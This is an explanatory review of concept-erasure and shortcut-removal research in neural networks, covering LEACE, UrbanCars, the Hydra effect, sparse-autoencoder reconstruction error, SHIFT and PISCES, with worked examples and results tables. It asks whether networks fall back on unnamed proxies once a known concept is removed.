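The covariance step alone removed about half of the leakage that LEACE left, so a good part of the surviving information in these models is fairly simple, unlike a product of many coordinates. The advantage of MANCE++ was clearest for gender, which correlates strongly with profession. With a limit of five points, MANCE++ reduced gender to chance in 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator did so in none. However, another table in the same paper shows Obliviator staying within the three-point limit in only 13 cases, with no leakage in any of them, which makes the comparison between the two methods less certain.

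Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that the zero they measured for MANCE++ is not a guarantee. MANCE repeatedly defeats small neural networks, and the final test uses another one. The kernel experiments give reason to doubt that the protection extends to very different probes. For each method that works in rounds, the researchers also reported the round with the least leakage on the test data, which makes the scores somewhat too favourable.

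Accuracy can also miss information about a rare concept. If 10 percent of faces wear hats, and some surviving pattern raises the chance of a hat to 40 percent for the faces that have it, "no hat" is still the best guess for every face. The probe's accuracy stays at 90 percent, and the measured leakage is zero.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block all nonlinear probes without doing damage, unless its designers know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form, and finding it would be as hard as breaking the encryption.

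### The cost of shared directions

Erasure also becomes harder when a network stores a wanted feature and an unwanted one in nearly the same direction. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives an exact lower limit on the distortion this causes. Let u and v be unit vectors for the wanted and unwanted features, and let r be the cosine of the angle between them. Any linear transformation that leaves u unchanged and sends v to zero must stretch some direction by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − r²).

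The part of u orthogonal to v is u − rv, which has length √(1 − r²). The transformation sends v to zero and leaves u unchanged, so it sends u − rv to u, which has length 1. It therefore stretches that part by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²).

| Cosine r between the two directions | Minimum amplification |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 |
| 1 or −1 | impossible |

Noise along the stretched direction grows by the same factor. Accepting some error reduces the stretching needed to separate the directions, but only slightly when they nearly coincide. Suppose r is 0.99 and the transformation can at most double any length. If it moves u by a distance δ and leaves v with length ε, then δ + 0.99ε must be at least 0.72.

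When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, some of the features' directions must overlap. Samanta and colleagues studied small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers, and placed two features, A and B, in opposite directions. LEACE reduced the AUC for detecting B from 0.853 to 0.502 but more than doubled the error in reconstructing A, from 0.020 to 0.044. This is consistent with the LEACE theorem, which guarantees the smallest average change to the representation but doesn't limit the damage to any particular feature. Turning down B's output instead left A unharmed, but B's signal remained inside the network, and in related tests the researchers could partly restore B's output.

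### Proxies for a concept and other routes to a behaviour

An ideal eraser would make the representation statistically independent of the concept. If the concept were gender, representations would follow the same distribution for women as for men. Quirke and Belrose note that this is possible in principle, by moving each class's distribution onto a common one while shifting the representations as little as possible overall. After such erasure, no probe of any kind could predict the concept better than chance, and nothing the network computed from the representation alone could depend on it.

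Full independence would remove every proxy that carries information about the concept, including those that nobody has named. A representation could still contain a trace of which college someone attended, but only in a form that revealed nothing about gender. Unnamed proxies could still survive under the weaker guarantees that existing methods provide.

Erasing a concept also removes other information that correlates with it. In the nurse-and-doctor example, 80 percent of women and 20 percent of men are nurses. If the answers are independent of gender, women and men must get "nurse" equally often. Suppose half of each group does. Then at least 30 percent of women are nurses who get "doctor", and at least 30 percent of men are doctors who get "nurse". Changing the proportion who get "nurse" can't improve overall accuracy, so even a system given everyone's true occupation could be at most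 70 percent accurate. Some methods preserve more of the correlated information by giving a weaker guarantee. SPLINCE, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* analyses, still blocks linear probes but preserves the covariance between the representation and the label for the main task.

Erasing a concept perfectly from each token's representation separately is not enough, because later layers can combine the representations. Suppose the concept z is either 1 or −1, and s is 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of z. If one token's representation contains s and the next contains sz, then s and sz are each independent of z, but a later layer can recover z by multiplying them. The representations that later layers receive must therefore be independent of z when taken together.

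Full independence from a concept would stop some unwanted behaviours but might not stop others. Bias against women is a statistical link between gender and the network's answers, so making everything that determines the answers independent of gender ends it. But a skill is dangerous because of its results, and the network may be able to reach the same results without the erased concept.

Suppose a model gives harmful instructions whenever a request names a certain toxin or describes the steps for making it. Each happens in half of all requests, independently of the other, so the model gives the instructions in 75 percent of cases. If a perfect eraser makes every request look as though it does not name the toxin, the model still gives them in 50 percent. The described steps are a proxy in the sense that they trigger the same behaviour, but they carry no information about whether the request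 names the toxin, so even a perfect eraser of the name can leave them intact.

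## When one cue is removed, does the network use another?

Even after one concept is perfectly erased, a trained network can still produce the same behaviour from other cues, but only if it already gives them some weight. A voting model illustrates how much those cues can contribute. Suppose a network must answer yes or no. One named cue is right in 95 percent of cases, and five unnamed cues are each right in 70 percent. The cues are independent given the label, meaning that for a given right answer, an error in one cue does not change the chance of an error in another.

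The most accurate way to combine such cues is to weight each by the logarithm of its odds of being right. The known cue gets log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and each unnamed cue gets log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The unnamed cues outweigh the known one only when all five disagree with it, so the network almost always gives the known cue's answer. The network is right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the known cue alone, so an auditor who switched off the five unnamed cues would conclude that they hardly mattered.

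If the auditor instead deletes the known cue and changes nothing else, the network takes a majority vote of the five unnamed cues and is right 83.7 percent of the time. With 25 unnamed cues, it would be right about 98 percent of the time.

These figures hold only if the cues are independent. The vote is right only 83.7 percent of the time if the 25 cues are really five cues with five copies each, and 70 percent of the time if they are all copies of one cue. The network must also give the unnamed cues some weight before the deletion. These weights can be tiny, because only their relative sizes matter afterwards, as long as nothing else in the network, such as a fixed preference for "yes", outweighs them. If they are zero, the network can only guess. Real networks can lack a usable fallback. The ImageNet network that Ramesh and colleagues tested without low frequencies fell to 0.1 percent accuracy,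 although other networks learned to classify pictures from fine detail alone.

### Word vectors that still cluster by gender

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) was an early warning about removal. It examined two methods for taking gender out of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Bolukbasi and colleagues' method sets each gender-neutral word's component along a "he" minus "she" direction to zero. Zhao and colleagues' method trains new embeddings that gather gender in the last number of each list, so that users can drop that number. Both methods greatly reduce bias as measured along the gender direction.

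Gonen and Goldberg left out words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother". From the remaining words, they took the 500 that had leaned most towards "he" before the treatment and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she". They then used an algorithm to sort these words into two clusters without using gender labels. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others.

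| Test | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | Direction deleted | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Clusters match gender | Last number dropped | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts gender | Direction deleted | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Classifier predicts gender | Last number dropped | 98.65% | 96.53% |

After the treatment, "nurse" is no longer closer to explicitly feminine words, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Deleting one direction hardly changes which words are neighbours. For example, if two word vectors have length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.50, and a component of 0.2 each along the gender direction, deleting that direction lowers their similarity only to 0.48.

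The classifier used the information left in the word vectors to recover which way each word had leaned along the deleted gender direction. The test words were the most strongly gendered in the vocabulary, which makes them easier to classify than typical words. Gonen and Goldberg argue that a résumé-screening system could still learn to favour men from such vectors, but they did not build one. LEACE and similar methods have since prevented linear probes from recovering a removed concept.

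The surviving cues are ordinary, since anyone can list a word's neighbours and see that they are stereotypically female occupations. The mistake was to assume that a convenient measure of gender captured all the gender information in the vectors.

### Two shortcuts in pictures of cars

With image classifiers, researchers can check whether the answers change as well as whether information remains. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars, a set of images that each show a car and another object pasted onto a background. The network has to classify the car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. In training, 95 percent of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95 percent have an urban object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars are paired at the same rates with country backgrounds, such as forest roads, and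 country objects, such as cows. The training set has 8,000 pictures, according to the paper's supplement, so the background and the object both mismatch the car in only about 20 of them.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 normally and then tried many methods for reducing its use of shortcuts. Some of these use labels for the background or the object in each picture. Group reweighting gives more weight to combinations on which the network does badly, and balancing resamples the pictures so that each combination is equally common. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to pictures with the same mix of cues as the training set.

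| Training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Reweighted, background labels | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Balanced, background labels | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Reweighted, object labels | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Balanced, object labels | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Reweighted, both sets of labels | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

Whenever a method used labels for only one shortcut, the network did worse on pictures in which the other misled it. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. The large losses from balancing may also arise partly because the network has fewer pictures from which to learn what the cars look like. If balancing keeps equal numbers of each combination of car and background, it can use only about 800 of the 8,000 pictures.

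The researchers retrained the networks in the table under new conditions, so the results are not evidence that a trained network switches cues by itself. The substitute cues were also familiar ones that they had planted. The experiment does show that a developer can correct one known shortcut and still have a network that fails because of another, equally ordinary one.

ImageNet contains a more surprising shortcut. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. When Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to the test pictures, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 percent, and it often answered "carton". Larger models with more training data were all affected too, but they lost much less accuracy, typically between 3 and 8 points. These models included versions of CLIP trained on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned pictures,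 some of which also show watermarked cartons. Although a watermark is easy to see and name, apparently nobody had thought to list it as a cue for cartons.

The evidence that removing one ImageNet shortcut strengthens another is weaker. After Li and colleagues retrained the last layer on pictures with altered textures, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 percentage points, up from 30. ImageNet has 50 test pictures per class, so the difference is three pictures. Most of the other increases were also small.

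### Greater reliance, or one fewer vote?

Removing the background cue can make a network do worse on images with misleading objects even if it relies on objects no more than before. Suppose the network gives the car a weight of 2 and the background and object weights of 3 each. Weights count as positive for cues that favor the right answer and negative for cues that favor the wrong one. If only the object is misleading, the total is 2 + 3 − 3 = 2, so the answer is right. Without the background, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, so the answer is wrong, even though the object's weight is still 3.

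*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses this effect in a linear model with independent cues. In the version where every cue is sometimes wrong, retraining on pictures with one cue randomised reduces that cue's weight to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. Accuracy can fall for some combinations of cues, but never for the worst one. In the example, the score for a picture whose background and object both mislead rises from −4 to −1, which is still wrong but closer to right.

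The UrbanCars results fit this account. With one shortcut corrected, accuracy on pictures where the other misleads should lie between the ordinary network's accuracy when one shortcut misleads and its accuracy when both do. It does for all four label-based methods, whichever shortcut the labels cover. Accuracy when both shortcuts mislead also improves in every case. These comparisons do not rule out increased reliance on the uncorrected shortcut, but they can be explained without it.

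Alavi also tested the theory on a ResNet-18 that had to distinguish cats from dogs in pictures with four planted cues: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each cue indicated the right animal 95 percent of the time. Removing a cue changed accuracy significantly for some combinations of cues, and 97.6 percent of those changes went in the predicted direction. Removing a helpful cue while a misleading one remained lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average. Removing all four cues raised accuracy on the worst combination from 0 to 70.9 percent. Alavi discloses that AI tools helped to draft the proofs and run the experiments, and nobody appears to have replicated the results yet.

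In a version with eight planted cues, randomising one cue rarely changed the network's answer, because the other seven outweighed it. In three of five training runs, a test that checked only for changed answers found none of the eight cues. A test that measured changes in the network's score found them all. So if an auditor deletes a concept and the answers stay the same, the network may still have been using that concept alongside others.

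### When a later layer makes up the loss

In the voting model, the remaining cues keep their weights, but parts of a language model can change their contribution during the same run, with no further training. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this in a model with 7 billion parameters, using prompts that require a fact, such as the sport a named athlete played.

Each layer of such a model adds a list of numbers to a running total, and the last step turns the total into a score for every possible next token. Researchers can therefore calculate how much a layer contributes directly to the score of the model's top answer. They can also replace the layer's output with its output for a different prompt and measure how far the score falls. McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. One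 would expect it to fall by at least that much, since later layers also depend on what the layer adds.

In the examples they examined closely, McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text. A later attention layer then contributed more to the answer's score, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some late feedforward layers, which process each position separately and normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. In an invented example, one attention layer adds 4 to the score, a later one adds 1, and the feedforward layers subtract 2, for a total of 3. After the first layer's output is replaced, the contributions might be 0, 2 and −1, so the score falls by 2 instead of 4. McGrath and colleagues describe the compensation as partial, and the score still fell on average.

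Dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so favors networks with backups, can't explain this result because the model was trained without it. Only one of the other attention layers changed much, which counts against rescaling as the cause. The model rescales the running total before it calculates the scores, so if ablation shrinks the total from a length of 10 to 8, every remaining contribution counts for 25 percent more. That would affect all the other attention layers equally. The weaker push from the feedforward layers may not involve a backup mechanism, since those layers may simply respond to how high the answer's score already is.

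This is better evidence of continued use than the experiments with retrained networks, but the researchers removed a component, not a concept. The later layer may hold a second copy of the same fact about the athlete, or retrieve it from the same words in the prompt. Nothing in the result suggests a bizarre substitute. Because another layer can compensate, a small drop in performance after an ablation is weak evidence that the ablated part was unimportant. The same is true of features that researchers find with sparse autoencoders.

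### Missing the concept and damaging the task

Removal can also fail because the method deletes the wrong thing. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023), Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues studied Waterbirds, a dataset of photographed birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In training, most waterbirds appear over water, so a classifier can use the background instead of the bird. The researchers knew each picture's background and had masks outlining the birds. They left pretrained networks unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on the networks' representations.

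They measured how strongly each number in a representation depended on pixels inside the bird's outline compared with pixels outside it, and kept only the numbers that depended most on the bird. They then tried a linear autoencoder, which re-expresses its input and learns to reconstruct the original from the result. This one split each representation into a part for the bird, a part for the background and a remainder. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

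| What the classifier used | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 2,048 numbers | 60.2% |
| The 100 numbers that depended most on the bird | 67.7% |
| The autoencoder's part for the bird | 78.7% |
| The 20 main directions within that part | 81.7% |
| All 2,048 numbers, trained with balanced backgrounds | 82.9% |

Selecting individual numbers helped only a little with ResNet-50 and made the results worse with DINOv2, whose numbers mostly mix bird and background. Darbinyan and colleagues conclude that removing a cue isn't straightforward even when it is fully known. But the autoencoder closed most of the gap, and once it had separated the background properly, there was little sign of another cue causing the same errors. This is evidence against the network switching to another cue in this case, although a fair test would need data with several strong shortcuts, and Waterbirds was designed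 with only one.

As with INLP, a probe's direction can differ from the direction in which a cue moves the representation, so deleting the probe's direction can leave part of the cue in place and damage unrelated information. Suppose a cue adds 1 to the first of two numbers and leaves the second unchanged. Both numbers have a standard deviation of 1, and their noise has a correlation of 0.8. The best linear probe subtracts 0.8 times the second number from the first to cancel some of the noise, and detects the cue 80 percent of the time. Deleting the direction (1, −0.8) leaves 62 percent of the cue's shift in place, so a new probe still detects it 59 percent of the time. The deletion also distorts the second number, which the cue does not affect. Deleting only the first number would have removed the cue completely.

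Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2024), in *From Hope to Safety*, measured this mismatch in image networks by adding a cue to pictures and recording how the representations changed. In VGG-16, directions from ordinary classifiers had a cosine similarity below 0.6 with the average change, compared with above 0.9 for a direction calculated from the correlation between the cue and each number in the representation.

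Removing a cue along the better direction could still harm the network. Dreyer and colleagues set each picture's value along that direction to the average for pictures without the cue. In X-rays of hands, where the cue was added brightness, this raised VGG-16's accuracy on pictures with the cue from 49.8 to 77.4 percent and hardly changed its accuracy on other pictures. In photographs of skin lesions, it lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy from 84.2 to 19.7 percent on pictures without the cue and from 62.9 to 29.6 percent on pictures with it. This was probably because the cue shared its direction with features the network needed. Fine-tuning the later layers to ignore that direction did much less harm, leaving accuracy at 78.7 percent without the cue and 75.6 percent with it.

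The researchers hid a nearly invisible message in the skin photographs of one class, using the last binary digit of the pixel values. VGG-16 relied on this cue so much that its accuracy fell from 76.2 to 34.9 percent when every test picture contained one. Fine-tuning against the cue's direction raised accuracy to 57.0 percent. A network can therefore depend on a cue that people can barely see. Researchers can partly remove that dependence if they know which pictures contain the cue, as they did here because they had added it themselves.

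### Reducing reliance on cues nobody has named

Several methods try to correct shortcuts without a list of them. JTT and EIIL train a first network briefly, use its predictions to infer which pictures a shortcut helps or misleads, and then adjust the training of a second network. These methods still corrected one shortcut at a time, and Li and colleagues found that which one depended on when the first network stopped training. After one pass through the UrbanCars data, the first network had mainly learned the background. EIIL then reduced the loss from misleading backgrounds from 15.3 to 4.2 points, but the loss from misleading objects rose from 11.2 to 24.7. After two passes, the first network relied more on the object, and the losses with EIIL were 21.5 points from misleading backgrounds and 6.8 from misleading objects.

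Changing the training procedure may work more broadly. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that networks rely less on shortcuts when trained with a higher learning rate, which means changing the weights in larger steps. The effect appeared in several kinds of image network and on several datasets, including digits whose colour usually predicts the correct label. It also appeared in a vision transformer on photographs of faces. On ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, networks trained with higher learning rates also seemed to depend less on the background.

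Their explanation begins with networks' tendency to learn easy shortcuts first. Large training steps quickly increase the scores, so the network becomes confidently wrong about the few examples in which the shortcut misleads. Suppose it misleads in 2.5 percent of examples, and the network scores every example 1 in favour of the shortcut's answer. Under the logarithmic penalty, the misled examples account for about 10 percent of the total penalty. If the score is 5, they account for 95 percent. Training then mostly corrects the network's reliance on the shortcut, even though nobody has identified the shortcut. In the experiments, the networks in which misled examples reached the largest share of the penalty during training also tended to do best once the shortcut stopped working.

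This mechanism works only when the shortcut fails on some training examples. If a cue is right for every example, relying on it never increases the penalty, whatever the step size. Training itself also fails if the steps are too large. Barsbey and colleagues leave the interaction between several shortcuts to future work, so it is unclear whether large steps would weaken 25 faint cues together or only the most prominent one.

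## How much of a large model can be named and cut out?

Higher learning rates can weaken shortcuts that no one has identified, but deleting a concept from a trained model requires an inventory of what the model represents. Researchers mostly build these inventories with sparse autoencoders. Proxies could survive in any activity that an autoencoder's dictionary of directions misses.

### How a sparse autoencoder builds its dictionary

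For a representation x, a sparse autoencoder computes a list of strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, most of them zero, and uses them to rebuild x:

x̂ = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

The directions v₁, v₂ and so on make up the dictionary, and researchers call them features. The constant b is the same for every input. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used 64 times as many features as there are numbers in a representation, which makes 32,768 features for a representation of 512 numbers. Training adjusts the directions, and the rule that computes the strengths, to lower the average of

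loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt representation. The second penalizes every active feature, so the autoencoder uses few of them. Some newer versions drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths. Others set every strength below a learned threshold to zero.

The penalty for using features determines which patterns the dictionary leaves out. Suppose a pattern has strength a along a direction at right angles to all the others. Recording it with strength f gives a loss of (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the best autoencoder records a pattern of strength 1 as 0.9 and ignores any pattern of strength 0.1 or less, whether or not the model uses it.

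Researchers name the features once training is finished. They read the texts in which a feature is most active and check which words become more or less likely when they switch it off. Large dictionaries have too many features for people to name, so another language model names them. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each feature from the texts in which it was most active. The model then predicted, from the explanation alone, whether the feature would be active in other texts.

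The method works on large models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, training dictionaries of up to 34 million features on a single middle layer. According to the abstract, the features respond to the same concept in several languages and in images, and researchers can use them to steer the model's behaviour.

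The number of features overstates how much of the model has a name. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, notes that many of the 34 million features were dead, meaning practically never active. It also warns that naming features after the examples that activate them most strongly gives "a false sense of security". Most of the time when the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Unnamed patterns can therefore occur in the weak activity of a named feature, as well as in what the dictionary leaves out. Deleting the bridge feature would remove its weak activity too, which would affect other texts in ways the name does not predict.

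### What the dictionary leaves over

The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. In Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights, Marks and colleagues found that this error made up between 1 and 15 percent of the variation in the representations. Even a small error can greatly affect the model's predictions, so researchers measure its effect by replacing x with x̂ while the model runs and recording how much worse it gets at predicting text.

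Researchers often report the quality of an autoencoder's reconstruction as the share of the loss recovered, which can make the damage look small. In an invented example, a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 10 when researchers delete a layer's output, and 2.2 when they replace that output with the reconstruction. The reconstruction has recovered 97.5 percent of the difference. But if training a model with ten times as much computing power lowers its loss by about 10 percent, the model with the reconstruction predicts text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. What the reconstruction misses would then account for much of the difference between a large model and its smaller predecessor.

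Larger dictionaries reduce the error. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that the error falls as a power law with the computing power used to train the autoencoder. The paper also predicts that a model as broadly capable as GPT-4 will need a very large number of features. However, Engels and colleagues point out that the best-fitting curve for error against dictionary size includes a constant, so some error would remain however large the dictionary.

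To find out what that remainder consists of, they studied autoencoders for Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They fitted the best linear formula for predicting the error from the original representation. If a dictionary has no feature for some direction, everything the model represents along it ends up in the error, and a linear formula can predict it. The formula predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder. This suggests that the autoencoders mostly fail to learn some sizeable groups of directions.

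Engels and colleagues called the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers, it stayed about the same size when the dictionary grew but the number of active features did not. Larger autoencoders also had trouble with mostly the same words as smaller ones. When the researchers added the linear or nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. The model therefore uses both parts, including the nonlinear one, which larger dictionaries do not seem to reduce.

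### Hidden proxies or a poor tool?

Sparse autoencoders are likely to miss the kind of proxy the claim describes. Suppose a representation contains 100 mutually perpendicular patterns, each with a strength of plus or minus 0.05. The sign of each pattern matches the writer's gender 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. With the sparsity penalty λ at 0.2, recording any one pattern would raise the loss. A single feature for their total would barely reduce it, because the part of the total that depends on gender has a strength of only 0.1. A later layer that adds up the 100 patterns would still identify the writer's gender correctly about 98 percent of the time. An auditor who deleted every feature labeled as gender-related would leave this signal in the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

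An autoencoder's nonlinear error can also come from ordinary features that its dictionary already contains. Suppose the autoencoder sets every strength below 0.5 to zero. If a feature for "plural noun" has a strength of 0.4, the error contains all of it, but at a strength of 0.6 the error contains none. No linear formula can reproduce an error that grows up to a threshold and then vanishes, so this error counts as nonlinear.

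The evidence on real models is mixed, but a good part of it suggests that the unexplained error comes from the autoencoder's limits. Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. These left about 54 percent of the linear part and 59 percent of the nonlinear part unexplained. Explanations of the features from the nonlinear part were about five percentage points less accurate. A second autoencoder can therefore describe over 40 percent of what the first one missed, with features that are only a little harder to name. By contrast, a slower, more thorough search for the best feature strengths in the original autoencoder reduced the total error by 3 to 5 percent and hardly changed the nonlinear part.

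Dictionaries trained for a particular subject also recover some of the missing activity. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used one to remove gender from a classifier of professional biographies. It worked better than a general dictionary, and it contained features that explained part of the general one's error. At least some of the missing activity was therefore an ordinary concept that the general dictionary had missed.

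The damage done by reconstruction errors also doesn't prove that they contain something special. An early study found that these errors harmed a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size did. Engels and colleagues recount that the difference disappeared when later researchers used a fairer comparison, in which they moved each representation towards that of another real text.

A more direct test is to delete the named features and leave the reconstruction error in place. Marks and colleagues did this in Pythia-70M for the task of matching a verb to its subject, as in "the athlete that the managers like does". Removing only a few features destroyed the model's ability to do the task, even though all of the reconstruction errors remained. If the errors had contained strong substitutes for those features, the model should have kept choosing the right verb. Later layers sometimes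 make up for a deleted component, but they did not restore this ability. The result counts against the model's continued use of such substitutes, though only for one grammatical skill in a very small model.

The errors were still necessary for the model to work properly. When Marks and colleagues instead kept the features and removed the errors from the running total that passes between layers, performance fell severely. Activity can be necessary for a task even if it can't perform the task alone.

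### What a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Anthropic's researchers separate the representations that a model is ready to express in words at a given moment, which they call the J-space, from the rest of its activity. These representations take part in silent reasoning. For example, once "France" is active in the J-space of Anthropic's model Claude, the model can use it to retrieve the country's capital, currency or continent.

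Anthropic reports that J-space patterns are smaller in magnitude than other representations and play no part in most of what the model does, including speaking fluently, recalling simple facts and using correct grammar. When the researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it still conversed normally but lost what they call higher-order cognitive functions.

This limits one possible way of auditing a model, which is to read everything it is ready to put into words and delete whatever looks dangerous, because much of the model's behaviour would continue. But researchers may still find it easy to name activity that the model cannot report. For example, the features that Marks and colleagues found for verb agreement detect whether a subject is singular or plural and where a relative clause begins, and grammarians have long had words for both. The J-space results are evidence that a large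 current model does most of its computation outside the part it can describe, but they don't show how much of that computation uses unfamiliar patterns.

### Deleting gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT, their removal method, on a task similar to the nurse-and-doctor example that introduced the claim. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's representations of real biographies to distinguish professors from nurses. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

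To find what the classifier depended on, the researchers used gradients to estimate how much its answers would change if each feature were set to zero, because testing every feature separately would take too long. Sixty-seven features had large effects. The researchers read examples of each, judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession, such as features that promote language associated with women, and set those 55 to zero. In the table, a gender score of 50 percent means the answers no longer depend on gender.

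| Classifier | Gets profession right | Answer matches gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 gender-related neurons switched off | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Because the four groups are equally large, the first two columns also show how the errors were distributed. The original classifier was right about 99 percent of the time on male professors and female nurses, but only about 25 percent of the time on the other two groups. After SHIFT, these figures were about 93 and 85 percent. Deleting 55 features reduced the gap from 75 points to 8, but lowered accuracy by about 7 points on the biographies that fitted the training pattern.

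Further training is the harder test, because Marks and colleagues used the same biographies in which gender always gave the right answer. If many strong proxies for gender had remained, the classifier should have learned to use them. But its dependence on gender fell slightly, leaving a gap of about 4 points. This is some of the clearest evidence in language models against the claim that proxies survive the removal of known concepts.

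However, the task was favourable because biographies of professors and nurses describe very different work, which left the classifier an excellent legitimate cue. Once that cue gives the right answer for nearly every biography, training does little to strengthen faint proxies. Those proxies would have more influence in a task where the legitimate cue is weak, such as predicting who will do well in a job.

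SHIFT partly addresses problems that nobody thought to look for. The researchers did not need to suspect gender beforehand, because the list of influential features would have revealed it. Choosing features by judgement also worked better than choosing them with gender labels. When the researchers used labels to pick the 55 features with the most influence on predicting gender, overall accuracy was the same but accuracy on the worst group was lower, at 62.9 percent. But someone still has to recognise that a feature is irrelevant, and the list contains only features with large individual effects, so a hundred faint patterns could all fall below the cut-off. Marks and colleagues could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the table, so they used gender labels to select which ones to delete, and this still worked much less well than deleting features.

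Later work has repeated the result on other models. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compared SHIFT with another method, CircuitLasso, on three language models. Like SHIFT, CircuitLasso ranks the features, and people then pick out those related to gender. It was about as accurate as SHIFT at naming professions and left gender scores near 50 percent, but needed fewer features and much less computing time on large models.

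### Editing knowledge in the weights

SHIFT switches features off while a model runs, so anyone with a copy of the model can switch them back on. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) presents PISCES, a method that changes the weights themselves. It is meant to remove everything a model knows about a subject, such as Harry Potter, guns or uranium.

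PISCES edits the feedforward layers, which seem to store much of a language model's factual knowledge. Such a layer contains thousands of fixed vectors, and its output is a weighted sum of them:

output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

The input determines the weights a₁, a₂ and so on, while the vectors w₁, w₂ and so on are part of the model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break each vector into features. They identified the Harry Potter features by the words each feature makes more or less likely, and checked the list by hand. Wherever one of these features was strong enough in a vector, they replaced its strength with a negative number. They then rebuilt the changed vectors and put them back into the model.

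They tried removing eleven subjects from Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. For each subject, the models answered 50 questions, and another language model marked the answers. The table compares PISCES with two methods that fine-tune the model to forget the subject. All figures are percentages of the original model's accuracy. For Harry Potter, "similar subjects" include *The Lord of the Rings*.

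| Model | Method | Removed subject | Similar subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 |
| Gemma | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 |
| Gemma | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 |
| Llama | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 |
| Llama | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 |
| Llama | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 |

PISCES removed most of the knowledge with little general damage, although the edited models lost 12 to 16 percent of their accuracy on similar subjects. On Llama, its lead over RMU on these measures is too small to be meaningful. The difference was clearer after further training, which restored less of the knowledge to models edited with PISCES.

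The quality of the dictionary limited the results. In Gemma, PISCES removed a subject more completely when the chosen features matched it closely (the correlation between the match and the remaining accuracy was −0.72). It did well on golf and baseball and worse on uranium, for which the dictionary had no clear feature. General knowledge suffered more when a subject required many features, probably because every rebuilt vector contains a small reconstruction error. To limit this damage, the researchers did not edit vectors with only weak traces of a subject, so some traces stayed in the model. They also did not edit the attention layers, which may store facts too. The surviving answers could therefore come from Harry Potter knowledge that the edit missed rather than from proxies.

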